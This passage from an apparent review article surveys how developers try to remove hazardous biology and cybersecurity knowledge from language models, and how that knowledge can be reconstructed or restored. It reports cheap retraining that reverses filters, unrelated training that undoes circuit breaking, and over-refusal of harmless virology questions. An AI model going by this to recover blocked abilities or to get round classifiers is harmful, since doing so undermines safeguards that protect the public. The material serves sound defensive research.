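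Simulation blurs this distinction somewhat. For example, Astra solved a problem about fluid flowing over a flat plate, which engineers could also study in a laboratory. The model could calculate the result because the equations of fluid flow are well known. Where scientists have equally reliable equations, a model may be able to replace a measurement with a calculation. Much of biology has no such equations, so high scores in theoretical physics are weak evidence that a model can reconstruct practical biological knowledge. They are stronger evidence that it can reconstruct knowledge in fields where a computer can check the answer, including parts of computer security.

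### Answers that add up in the user's head

The user can also draw the inference, so even a model that reasons poorly can give away the secret. Suppose a zoo does not want the public to know which of its 16 tigresses is pregnant. Visitors may ask which ones get extra food, which are in quiet enclosures, which have seen the vet this month and which are off display. Each answer lists eight names, and no single list reveals much. But a visitor who knows how zoos treat pregnant animals can compare the lists and may find only one tigress on all four.

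Information theory, the mathematical study of uncertainty that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, offers a way to measure this. If *S* is the secret and *A*₁ to *A*ₖ are the answers, the amount they reveal is

$$I(S;A_1,\ldots,A_k)=H(S)-H(S\mid A_1,\ldots,A_k)$$

Here *H* is the remaining uncertainty in bits. With 16 equally likely tigresses, *H* is four bits, because finding the right one takes four yes-or-no questions. If each list halves the number of candidates, each list reveals one bit. The visitor then has a one-in-eight chance of guessing correctly after one list and knows the answer after four.

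Several answers together can leak more than the sum of what each leaks separately. In the earlier example of the secret digit, neither the published 1 nor the database's 7 revealed anything about the digit on its own, but the two together revealed it completely. A filter that allowed any answer revealing less than a tenth of a bit would have let both through.

Differential privacy lets a database operator keep a running total of how much the answers could reveal about any one person's record. If each of *k* answers satisfies the standard with parameter ε, then all of them together satisfy it with parameter *k*ε. The operator can set a limit and stop answering when the total reaches it. But knowledge of a scientific subject is spread over many documents, and nobody has worked out a comparable limit for a whole field.

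The information-theory measure is also hard to apply to a real subject. It requires identifying every possible secret and giving each a probability, and the probabilities depend on what the user already knows. The visitor who had never heard how zoos treat pregnant tigresses, for example, would learn nothing from the lists.

Researchers can instead have a person or another model stand in for the user. They ask the stand-in about the target, both with and without a set of answers to work from, and compare the results. Wei and colleagues took a related approach, using a judge model to rate how strongly the remaining facts supported a deleted one. Zhao and colleagues' hints also provide a rough measurement, since they show how much a given amount of outside help improves a model's chance of recovering an algorithm.

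The result depends on who or what stands in for the user. A weak stand-in may miss a connection an expert would see, which makes the answers look safer than they are. A strong stand-in may already know the target or be able to derive it unaided, so the answers add little to its score even if they would greatly help someone who knows less. Researchers therefore need to test several stand-ins with different levels of expertise.

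To prevent this kind of leak, a company has to consider the answers a user has already received as well as the latest question, and tracking queries has the same weaknesses here as in databases. If it refuses whenever the combined answers might be harmful, it will also turn away many students and researchers, who normally ask series of related questions when learning a subject.

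## What happens when a field is left out and its neighbours are kept

Data filtering comes closest to removing knowledge completely. After unlearning, a correct answer may come from traces of the removed knowledge left in the weights, as Zhao and colleagues suspected for some of the reinvented algorithms in their study. A model trained on filtered data has no such traces unless the filter missed something. If it answers questions about the missing field better than chance, and nobody supplied the answers, then either some text on the field got through the filter or the model inferred the answers from the rest of its training.

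### Ordinary biology without the hazardous part

In August 2025 Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues published *Deep Ignorance*, a study by the AI laboratory EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They used all the text for one model, and filtered out documents related to biological threats before training the others.

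The filter used a list of specialist terms. Its strictest version dropped every document that contained at least two of them, removing 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a classifier checked the suspicious documents from the final stage and kept those it classed as harmless, so the filter dropped only 4.96% of that stage's documents.

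The researchers tested the models on the biology questions from WMDP, the benchmark of proxy knowledge, but these were easy to game. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, nearly twice the 25% expected from guessing. They therefore discarded every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a harder version with 1,076 questions, in which the model never saw the options together. Instead, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer as a reply to the question.

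On the harder version, the filtered models scored at about chance. On the multiple-choice version, they also scored lower than the unfiltered model, though not as low as models with the best safeguards added after training. They showed no apparent loss in reading comprehension, common sense or general knowledge outside biology.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models on the missing subject to see how quickly they would learn it. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with existing safeguards. Training on unrelated encyclopaedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts how a finished model processes a harmful subject, but did not change the filtered models' scores. Circuit breaking had only hidden the knowledge, while the filtered models apparently had no hidden knowledge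 to recover.

The filtered models could still use information in the prompt. The researchers had another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, asking for ones that only an expert could answer unaided but anyone could answer with the abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the model was both trained further and given the abstracts.

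The abstracts resupplied the missing facts. The result shows that the models had kept enough general understanding to use those facts once they were provided. It does not show that the models could have reconstructed anything, because reading an answer off a page takes very little inference. The researchers point out that a person with a search engine could often find the same facts without the model. They also suggest that a company could make use of this behaviour by letting a filtered model consult a restricted database when it is working for a trusted user.

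### Why small models are a weak test of reconstruction

The filtered models scored near chance even though they had read a great deal of ordinary text, including science. This is evidence that a model does not automatically fill in a missing field from the science around it.

But the models had hardly any opportunity to work anything out, because they lacked the extra training that turns a language model into an assistant and had to respond at once. In the harder test, they wrote nothing. Size is only part of the problem, since one of the models in Zhao and colleagues' experiment had just four billion weights and still reinvented half of the 20 missing algorithms. That model, however, could reason in writing, run its code and try again.

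The filter also removed harmless documents. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous biology documents only at a setting where 56% of the documents it flags are harmless. Some of those harmless documents may have contained supporting facts that a narrower filter would have left for the models to reason from. Some WMDP questions are also about what happened in particular experiments, which nobody could deduce from a textbook.

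Small improvements in score are hard to interpret too. O'Brien and colleagues added deliberately false biology documents to the training text, expecting the models' scores to fall further, but the scores often rose. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology made the models better at finding shortcuts in the questions. A filtered model may therefore score a little above chance without having retained or inferred the answers.

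Filtering has worked much less well against toxic language. Two other research teams removed toxic and other harmful text from training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because toxicity requires no precise knowledge, while a scientific fact is precise and comes from few documents. A model can build an insult it has never read out of ordinary words, but it can't produce a correct measurement that way. If this explanation is right, filtering works best on the facts that are hardest to reconstruct.

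### Removing medicine and keeping biology

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford removed medicine from the training data and kept biology, a neighbouring field. Medicine depends heavily on biology, so this comes close to a direct test of whether a model can work out the first from the second. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights on educational web pages.

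One study compared two ways of filtering medicine out of a model's training data. The first dropped whole documents about medicine. The second dropped individual tokens, so if an article about farming had a sentence on vaccines, it removed the medical words and kept the rest. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens did less damage to the model's ability in biology.

Rathi and Radford measured how much medicine a model had lost by calculating how much filtering slowed its learning of the subject. If a filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thousandth of the computing power, the slowdown is 1,000-fold. For their largest model, filtering documents caused a slowdown of about 30-fold, and filtering tokens caused one of more than 7,000-fold. Both kinds of filtering had less effect on smaller models.

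The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their performance in other subjects did not drop noticeably, except for a slight decline in biology with the token filter. When the researchers asked common health questions in an open-ended format, the token-filtered models were correct roughly a tenth as often as the unfiltered one, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

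These models were trained on plenty of biology but could not derive medicine from it. However, they were even smaller than the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and much of medicine consists of facts that doctors had to observe, such as which symptoms accompany which disease. A biologist who had never studied medicine would also fail many of the examination questions.

Rathi and Radford mention that their classifier looks for text that contains medical knowledge, so their filter keeps text that improves a model's medical ability without containing any. This seems to make little difference in a small model, but a model that reasons well could use that text to reconstruct more of the missing knowledge.

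### Leftover text or inference

Suppose a developer removes every article about bees from a model's training text but keeps the articles about honey, flowers and wasps. The model might still learn from an article about honey that bees dance to show each other where the flowers are. It might also infer that bees have six legs, because it has learned that bees are insects and that insects have six legs. A better filter would remove the sentence about dancing, but the developer could only prevent the inference about legs by removing some of the information about insects.

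An experiment by Shilov and colleagues helps distinguish these possibilities. They trained models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. A weak filter dropped only the articles classified as biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. A strict filter also dropped medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. The strictly filtered model was worse at predicting biology text than the weakly filtered one, which must therefore have learned some biology from the neighbouring articles.

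The researchers also tested knowledge localization, which uses training to confine a subject to a compartment that the developer can delete. Roland and colleagues later applied this approach to larger models. During training on some of the articles about other subjects, the researchers switched off the biology compartment so that the rest of the model learned to work without it.

The method still works well when text is not labelled correctly. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. The rest of the model learned only as much Spanish from them as it would normally learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of that number. Once the compartment had begun to specialise in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text, like labelled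 text, mostly changed the compartment.

On Wikipedia, localization removed more biology than either filter, and the localized model remained better at the neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered one. This suggests that the weakly filtered model learned much of its biology directly from passages in the neighbouring articles. The localized model trained on the same articles, so if their chemistry and medicine had been enough to infer the biology, that model should have been able to infer it too.

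That is only a hint, because models this small can barely reason. They were also too small to take the WMDP test, so the researchers measured only how well the models predicted text. A large model might show the opposite pattern, with little of the field left after careful filtering but a good deal inferred from the neighbouring subjects.

### Protein models that have never seen a virus

Proteins are chains of amino acids, which biologists write as strings of letters. A protein language model learns from millions of these strings by filling in hidden letters. Scientists use such models to predict how proteins behave. Because the models could also help someone design a dangerous virus, the developers of the biological models Evo 2 and ESM3-open left many viruses out of the training data.

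*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026) tested this precaution on models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, trained on equal amounts of data. Some models were trained on every kind of protein. For others, the researchers removed sets of viral proteins, ranging from those of viruses that infect humans to all viral proteins and their close relatives.

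The models were tested on filling in hidden letters, predicting the effects of mutations, and predicting which parts of a folded protein touch. Filtering made them worse at all three tasks for viral proteins, although in the smaller models the effect on some tasks was too slight to detect. Performance on other proteins hardly changed.

The loss grew with the size of the model. In the mutation task, a score of 1 means the model ranks mutations in the same order as laboratory measurements do. The score for viral proteins rose by 0.196 from the smallest unfiltered model to the largest, but by only 0.071 among models trained without viral proteins. Both kinds of model improved by about 0.23 on non-viral proteins.

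These averages conceal large differences between viruses. One family accounted for about three-quarters of the largest model's loss in the letter task. It was also the only family for which the researchers could be confident that mutation predictions had got worse. Filtering may therefore have barely reduced some abilities that a developer would want to remove.

When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families from the training data, a model with 650 million weights lost ability mainly on those families. It could not make up for the missing data by generalising from the neighbouring families that remained.

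However, the largest filtered model regained part of a missing ability from permitted data alone, which is a modest form of reconstruction. The researchers trained it further on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter had allowed. Its average score for mutations in viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score. On a second set of viral measurements, the same training closed 33% of the gap. The unfiltered model also improved with this training and stayed ahead.

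The filtered models performed about as well as the unfiltered ones after training on the viral proteins that the researchers had withheld. The training cost less than $80 in computing time, even for the largest model. In the letter task, the largest model needed three to six times as much computing power to recover as the next largest. Bigger models learned faster from each batch of data, but filtering had left them further behind.

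The $80 does not include finding the data, which is easy for proteins because most known sequences are public. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the computing to reverse the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 if suitable text were already available. Such text may be much harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP test and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, even though they were fairly harmless. The $80 and $100 figures both assume that someone already has the missing data, so they do not indicate how hard it would be to reconstruct the knowledge without it.

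### Cybersecurity and ordinary programming

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets an outsider interfere with the program, and an exploit is a program that takes advantage of one. Programmers have to debug their code, and finding vulnerabilities is so similar to ordinary debugging that a developer can hardly train a good programming model without teaching it some of the same skill.

Anthropic has tried to limit this skill in several of its Claude models. When it released Claude Opus 4.7, it said that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning to reduce them more than its other abilities. Anthropic did not explain in the announcement what these efforts were or how well they worked.

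Opus 4.7 still had a good deal of cyber ability. Anthropic later ranked it and its successor, Opus 4.8, above Claude Sonnet 5 at cyber tasks, though far below Claude Mythos 5. This ranking does not show how much the efforts achieved, because that would require comparing Opus 4.7 with an otherwise identical model trained without them.

Anthropic took a different approach with Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. According to *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the company intentionally avoided training this model or Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. This is a weaker measure than filtering, because the models' training data may still include a great deal of text about security.

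Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 compares that model with Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. The table shows some of the results, all obtained with safeguards switched off.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source targets in which the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Those targets for which it built a complete exploit | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Working exploits for known Firefox flaws, in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
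| Working exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Simulated attacks with several stages completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Anthropic did not deliberately train either Opus model for cyber tasks, but the newer one, Opus 5, produced six times as many working Firefox exploits as the older one. Anthropic attributes Opus 5's cyber skill to general improvements in capability. Opus 5 had also become almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws, but remained well behind at exploiting them. This may be because programming skill carries over best to the security tasks that most resemble programming, and programmers routinely look for bugs but few need to turn them into attacks.

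The missing training may explain part of the remaining gap, a view the blogger thezvi takes in *Claude Opus 5*. This is plausible because Opus 5 matches or beats Mythos 5 on many tests outside security. But the two models differ in other ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the training.

The gap also depends on the test. The UK AI Security Institute tried an early version of Opus 5 on simulated computer networks and found it about as capable as Mythos 5. On one network with weak security, the model completed the whole attack in eight of ten attempts. The institute cautions that its networks are small and nobody was actively defending them.

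Anthropic added classifiers to Opus 5, similar to those on Claude Fable 5, rather than relying on the gap in its training to make it safe. It still allows Opus 5 to look for flaws in source code, because programmers need this to fix their own software.

Fable 5 illustrates the alternative to removal, which is to leave the knowledge in the model and block its use. Anthropic (2026) describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of a single model. Fable 5, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that block high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 answered the blocked requests when Fable 5 launched in June 2026. When Anthropic released Opus 5, it began sending blocked biology requests to that model instead. The Bloomberg Law headline is misleading,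 because the capabilities are still in Fable 5's weights.

Classifiers can block a dangerous answer whether the model remembered it or worked it out, while filtering can only keep the model from reading it. For a skill like exploiting software, which seems to grow out of general programming ability, blocking answers may matter more than removing the ability from the weights. But classifiers only protect a model that the company runs itself, since anyone who downloads a model can leave them out.

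### Larger models lose more but reason better

Filtering had a greater effect on larger models in both the medical and the protein experiments. Roland and colleagues found the same trend in language models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, as Maiwald and colleagues note. Filtering may work even better on the leading models, which are far larger, but this is not certain.

However, these studies measure what a filtered model has lost relative to an unfiltered model of the same size. The filtered model can fall further behind and still improve. To see how, let *C* be the computing power used in training, and suppose that a model's error in predicting text from the missing field falls as a power of *C*. The error is *aC*^(−α) for an unfiltered model and *bC*^(−β) for a filtered one, where β is smaller than α because the filtered model improves more slowly. An unfiltered model needs only computing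 power *C′* to match the filtered model's error:

$$C'=\left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\alpha}C^{\beta/\alpha},\qquad \frac{C}{C'}=\left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/\alpha}C^{\,1-\beta/\alpha}$$

The slowdown that Rathi and Radford report is the ratio *C*/*C′*. By this measure, filtering can become more effective even as the filtered model gets better at predicting the forbidden subject. Suppose β is half of α and the developer uses a hundred times as much computing power. The slowdown becomes ten times larger, but so does *C′*, the computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict the subject equally well. The filtered protein models also got better at viral mutations as they grew.

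None of these studies tested what happens when a large filtered model can reason at length. They measured how well models predicted text, answered immediately or wrote short replies. The largest model had 6.9 billion weights. The evidence that models can derive new results comes from much stronger models, such as those that solved most of the physics problems in TheoPhysEval without searching the web.

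Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages that a filter misses, or from a few examples in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues raise a similar concern, citing research which found that the number of deliberately planted documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. If the same is true of hazardous text, larger models will need more accurate filters, because a filter that misses the same proportion of a larger training set lets more documents through.

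Which trend matters more probably depends on the field. The protein models could not make up for missing viral families by studying other viruses, and the small medical models could not work out medicine from biology. In such fields, better reasoning would help a model work out what follows from general principles, but not facts that somebody had to measure. In cybersecurity, the neighbouring skill supplies much of the method, and a computer can check the result. One Anthropic model's cybersecurity ability rose steeply even though the company had left out the training meant to teach it. But Anthropic had not removed text about cybersecurity from the training data, which weakens this result as evidence against filtering.

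Rathi and Radford think that filtering would still be useful even if very capable models could reconstruct the missing knowledge. Such a model would have to reason at length about the forbidden subject, which would give a classifier much more text from which to detect the attempt. This argument, like Roger's for monitoring a model's chain of thought, does not apply to downloaded models.

Researchers could run a more decisive experiment by training two large models on the same text, with one field left out for one of them. They would let both models reason in writing for as long as needed, then compare their answers. They could leave out a harmless field such as medicine, as Rathi and Radford did, so that a successful reconstruction would not create a hazard. The main obstacle is the cost of training a leading model twice.

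## How much neighbouring knowledge to remove, and at what cost

A developer worried that a model will reconstruct the target knowledge can remove more of the knowledge around it, but it is difficult to decide how much. Bogen and colleagues give the example of an image generator that is not supposed to draw Spiderman. If the developer deletes only the copyrighted images of Spiderman, the training data may still contain photographs of people in Spiderman Halloween costumes, and the model can learn from those. Deleting everything to do with comic books, spiders, the human form and the colours red and blue might work, but the generator would be bad at drawing almost anything.

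The data do not show where between these extremes the developer should stop. Bogen and colleagues think any general-purpose technology has this problem, and they compare language models to personal computers. A toaster cannot design a weapon, but it can only make toast, and nobody has found a way to build a computer that can do everything except one forbidden task.

### Three ways to draw the line

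In the earlier bee example, a developer wants a model not to know that bees have six legs, but the model can infer it from the fact that bees are insects.

One option is a buffer zone, where the developer removes everything near the target, including articles about honey, wasps and other insects, without having to work out how anyone would make the inference. Shilov and colleagues' strict filter, which also dropped the subjects next to biology, worked this way. The amount of material lost can rise very quickly as the zone widens. *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment* (2025) applied a keyword filter to CORD-19, a large collection of research papers on coronaviruses. The mildest setting removed 0.46% of the records, the middle one 20.87% and the strictest 70.40%. Many of the removed papers may have been no use for reconstructing anything, because a keyword filter doesn't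 check what could be inferred from a paper.

Another option is to remove only a fact that completes the derivation, such as the fact that bees are insects. The method that removes the fewest supporting facts needed to block a derivation did this for the Harry Potter characters. This option keeps the most knowledge, but the developer has to find the derivations first, and the user may already know some of the premises. Bogen and colleagues imagine someone who knows everything needed to make a toxic molecule except the details of one chemical reaction. A harmless answer about that reaction would complete the recipe. Another user might lack a different piece, so a developer who tried to guard against every user would have to remove most of the model's knowledge of chemistry.

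The developer could also follow a written guide and remove only what it names, for example "the number of legs of any insect that makes honey". Everything else would stay in the model, and an outsider could check whether the developer had followed the guide. But a guide only covers the inferences its writers foresaw, and experience with overclassification suggests that unnecessary entries can stay in it for years. Developers do not yet have an authoritative guide for biology. Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security said in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that there was "no expert-backed guidance on which data poses meaningful risks". Some developers therefore make their best guess and leave out data on viruses.

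A developer could combine these approaches by starting with a short guide, testing whether the finished model can still reconstruct the target, and removing supporting facts only where it succeeds. This would avoid a wide buffer zone.

### Harmless knowledge that disappears

Developers usually check for damage with broad tests of general knowledge, which can miss a lot. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) looked for harmless questions that a model could answer well before unlearning but not afterwards. They call these knowledge holes.

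They searched in two ways. For adjacent knowledge, they had a language model pick keywords from the forget set and write harmless questions about them. If a text in the forget set described mixing two chemicals, for example, a question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. For what they call latent knowledge, they trained another model to write questions that the unlearned model would answer badly, rewarding it most for valid questions that produced gibberish. They then discarded questions that were invalid or could be answered from the forget set.

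A judge model rated each answer from 1 to 10. The table shows the share of answers that got the lowest rating after unlearning, and each model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

| Unlearning method | Adjacent questions rated 1 | Latent questions rated 1 | MMLU before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with mismatched answers | 38.5% | 89.4% | 53.5%, 51.2% |
| Gradient ascent with a limit on drift | 75.2% | 89.4% | 53.5%, 51.6% |
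| Negative preference optimization | 31.7% | 82.3% | 53.5%, 53.6% |
| Disrupting internal activity (RMU) | 45.7% | 98.7% | 58.5%, 57.4% |

Before unlearning, none of the adjacent answers and at most 1% of the latent ones got the lowest rating. Li and colleagues had released the RMU model with their work on the WMDP benchmark. The model lost about one percentage point on MMLU but could no longer answer coherently when asked how virology relates to medicine and molecular biology.

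For the latent set, Ko and colleagues kept only questions that had already made the unlearned model fail during the search, so a high failure rate was inevitable. The figures of 82% to 99% therefore show that a program can find such questions, not how often the models fail ordinary ones. The adjacent figures are a better guide to what a user might experience, because those questions were written without reference to how the unlearned models performed. For RMU, however, only 105 of the original 1,000 adjacent questions remained after the researchers discarded the unsuitable ones.

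Repairing the holes was difficult. When Ko and colleagues trained one model on the questions it had failed, its answers to adjacent questions recovered, but it again gave harmful answers to 10% of the prompts it was supposed to have forgotten. With another version of the repair, the figure was 90%. They also tried three rounds of adding the failed questions to the retain set and repeating the unlearning from the start. After each round the model gave no harmful answers, but another search found new holes, and at least 87% of the answers to those questions got the lowest rating.

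These results suggest that a developer who widens an unlearning target to prevent reconstruction should test the neighbouring subjects directly, using questions that require written answers. All these methods change a model that has already been trained, so the results do not show that data filtering leaves similar gaps in a model's knowledge.

### Separating harmful uses from harmless ones

Many subjects have both harmful and harmless uses, so some researchers try to remove knowledge of the harmful uses and keep the rest of the subject. *ConceptGuard* tests this with 2,583 pairs of texts covering 68 concepts, such as encryption and social engineering. Each pair contains a harmful and a harmless use of one concept. For encryption, the two uses might be hiding evidence of a fraud and protecting patients' records.

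The researchers trained models on both halves of the pairs, then used four methods to unlearn the harmful half. A judge model rated how helpful the answers to harmless questions were and how harmful the answers to harmful questions were, both from 0 to 1. The main score is the difference:

$$\text{Separation}=\text{Help}-\text{Harm}$$

On the eight-billion-weight Llama 3.1, the best method scored 0.52 for help and 0.21 for harm, a separation of 0.31. Gradient ascent reduced harm to 0.08, but help fell to 0.22. Another copy of the model, trained only on the harmless half, scored 0.67 for help and 0.05 for harm, a separation of 0.62. So a model can learn the harmless uses without the harmful ones, at least on this test, and much of the damage seems to come from trying to separate them after it has learned both.

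Some concepts were much easier to separate than others, and which ones were easy depended on the model. Automation was among the three easiest for three of the four methods on a small Qwen model, but among the three hardest for every method on Llama. A developer therefore can't assume that a concept that was easy to separate in one model will be easy to separate in another. *ConceptGuard* concentrates on harms such as fraud and disinformation and leaves out catastrophic hazards such as bioterrorism, so it does not show how well these methods would separate vaccine research from weapons research.

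*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) presents a mathematical method meant to protect the harmless uses. A model turns each word of a prompt into long lists of numbers, which can be thought of as arrows in a space with thousands of dimensions. The method finds the main directions of the arrows that harmless questions produce, then allows unlearning to change only how the model handles the other directions.

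Suppose there were only two directions, east and north, and harmless questions always produced arrows pointing due east. A harmful question produces an arrow pointing north-east. The method ignores the eastward part of every arrow when it applies the change, so the change affects the harmful question but not the harmless ones. In general, let *V* hold the protected directions, *W* the original weights of a layer and Δ*W* the change that unlearning would make. The new weights are

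$$W'=W+\Delta W\,P,\qquad P=I-VV^{\top}$$

If an arrow *h* lies entirely within the protected directions, *Ph* is zero and *W′h* equals *Wh*, so the layer's output is unchanged. Real arrows do not lie entirely within those directions. In the layers that Ronchetti changed, about 8% of the directions accounted for 95% of the variation in harmless questions. Protecting only those directions left plenty of room for changes, but it also left the other 5% of the variation unprotected.

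One Qwen model with four billion weights went from complying with 17.9% of harmful requests to 1.5%, and it still responded to every harmless question. Ronchetti counted any answer to a harmless question as a success unless it was a refusal, even if it was wrong. The model's score on the WMDP cybersecurity questions fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%. IBM's Granite fell from 38.4% to 28.1% on those questions, but its general knowledge score also fell, from 52.4% to 32.3%.

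Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers models towards refusing and does not erase the underlying facts. It hardly increased refusals in a model that almost never refused harmful requests before unlearning. Retraining the unlearned Qwen model on hazardous text for 100 steps did not raise its WMDP score. This is weak evidence that the method resists retraining, because unlearning had lowered the score by only about one point. The model still had so much of the knowledge that there was little to recover or reconstruct.

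### Marking the knowledge and keeping it

Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, argue that hazardous knowledge should not be removed, because a model needs it to refuse precisely. Bogen and colleagues make a similar point about filters, since a program that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to be able to recognise him.

Their method, token inoculation, further trains a finished model on biology papers, with a special marker in front of each sentence that a program scores as hazardous. In the main experiment, the program marked about 40% of the sentences. The researchers then train the model to answer hazardous questions when the marker is present and to refuse them when it is absent. The company running the model never supplies the marker in normal use, so the model should refuse.

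On a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, token inoculation lowered the WMDP biology score from 79.2% to 17.9%. This is below the 25% expected from guessing because refusals count as wrong answers. The average score on general tests fell from 79.7% to 74.2%. Ordinary refusal training lowered the WMDP score more, to 1.9%, but the general average fell to 47.9% because the model also refused many harmless questions.

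The advantage was smaller when the models had to write their own answers. The inoculated model refused 87.9% of the hazardous questions, but also 30.1% of harmless virology questions. It answered 29.5% of the virology questions correctly, compared with 34.3% for the original model and 21.7% after ordinary refusal training.

Lee and colleagues also found that an unlearned model's answer can be wrong overall and still give a user some useful details, which multiple-choice tests miss. A model unlearned with RMU hardly ever refused a hazardous question and usually answered it incorrectly. But 13.8% of its answers contained practical details that at least one of three judge models flagged as usable for harm, compared with 6.9% for the inoculated model.

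The researchers tested whether hazardous knowledge improves refusals by varying the share of correct answers in the marked training questions from 30% to 100%. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge distinguished better between hazardous and harmless questions. The correlation was 0.54 across 24 training runs, which supports the idea but leaves much of the variation unexplained.

Token inoculation suppresses the target knowledge but leaves it in the weights, and the training may even strengthen it. Lee and colleagues assume that the company keeps the weights private and controls the marker. Anyone who obtains published or stolen weights has a model trained to give the hazardous answers. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the method unsuitable by itself for a model that anyone can download.

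For a private model, the method avoids the damage caused by removing a buffer zone of neighbouring knowledge. But a user can still collect supporting facts one at a time and combine them, because the method is designed to keep the model answering harmless questions.

### A full model for some users and a reduced one for others

A developer could offer two models instead of choosing one boundary for everybody. Shilov and colleagues suggest making both in a single training run, by deleting the compartment that holds the hazardous subject from one copy and keeping it in the other. In their Wikipedia experiment, this training needed about 5% more computing power to reach the same general ability. They suggest giving the full version to trusted users for purposes such as medical research and biosecurity defence. Teaching a reduced model the missing subject later might not work as well, because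 some evidence suggests that models learn a subject better during their original training.

If only the reduced model exists, people whose legitimate work is closest to the hazard lose most, such as vaccine developers, doctors who treat infectious diseases and programmers who defend computer networks. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models refuse the right biology questions, describes blocking legitimate scientific queries as a weakness of broad safety filters. A well-funded attacker may lose less than a small hospital laboratory, because the attacker can hire people who already know the missing material.

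A full model for vetted users would also make a wide buffer zone more acceptable. The developer could remove much of virology from the public version to make reconstruction harder, while vetted virologists kept the full model. But the loss would then fall on people who have a good reason to ask but no credentials, such as students, journalists and scientists at institutions the developer does not recognise.

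Somebody also has to decide who qualifies for access. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes several levels of access based on the tool's risk. It also gives criteria for judging whether a user is legitimate and advice on verifying identities. Such checks cannot control who uses a full model once someone has stolen or leaked it.

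### Grading training data by hazard

A shared system of hazard grades could give developers the written guide they lack. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose five Biosecurity Data Levels, numbered 0 to 4, for data about disease-causing organisms. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. Level 1 covers data from which a model could learn the general patterns of certain viruses. Levels 2 and 3 cover data from which it could learn what makes viruses dangerous to animals and to people, respectively. Level 4 covers data on variants more dangerous than the known natural ones.

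The restrictions increase with the level. For the most sensitive data, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend secure research environments, where approved scientists run their programs on the data without taking a copy away. If someone trained a model there on highly hazardous data, the weights would have to stay there too. To limit the harm to medicine, governments would lift the restrictions on data about any organism causing a serious outbreak. The proposal concentrates on newly created data, so it would do little about data that is already public.

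The levels mostly grade one type of data at a time, although they cover some combinations. For example, a list of genetic sequences may be at level 1, while the same sequences labelled with their effects may be at a higher level. The label connects two kinds of information in one record. The proposal has no grade for separate datasets that become hazardous only when a model learns from all of them. It mentions unusual combinations of datasets only as a sign that someone may be misusing their access.

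This gap follows from Bloomfield and colleagues' stated assumption that data mainly gives a model abilities closely related to what the data describes. They acknowledge that the levels would need revision if models could generalise well enough from a few types of data. The protein models in the previous section give some reason for concern, because the non-viral measurements that restored part of a filtered model's missing ability would mostly be at level 0.

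*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) grades AI systems instead of data. A system's level depends jointly on what it can do, who can use it and how serious the consequences could be. Grading the finished system could catch an ability that came from an unexpected combination of harmless datasets, but only after a developer had trained the system and someone had tested it for that ability. The paper presents its levels as a rough aid to policy, and nobody has validated them as a measure of risk.

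To grade combinations of data in advance, researchers would have to train models on different sets of data and compare what the models can do. Bloomfield and colleagues call for experiments that include or exclude particular datasets. Testing every combination would quickly become impractical, since even 20 types of data form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Researchers would first need some idea of which types might support the same inference.
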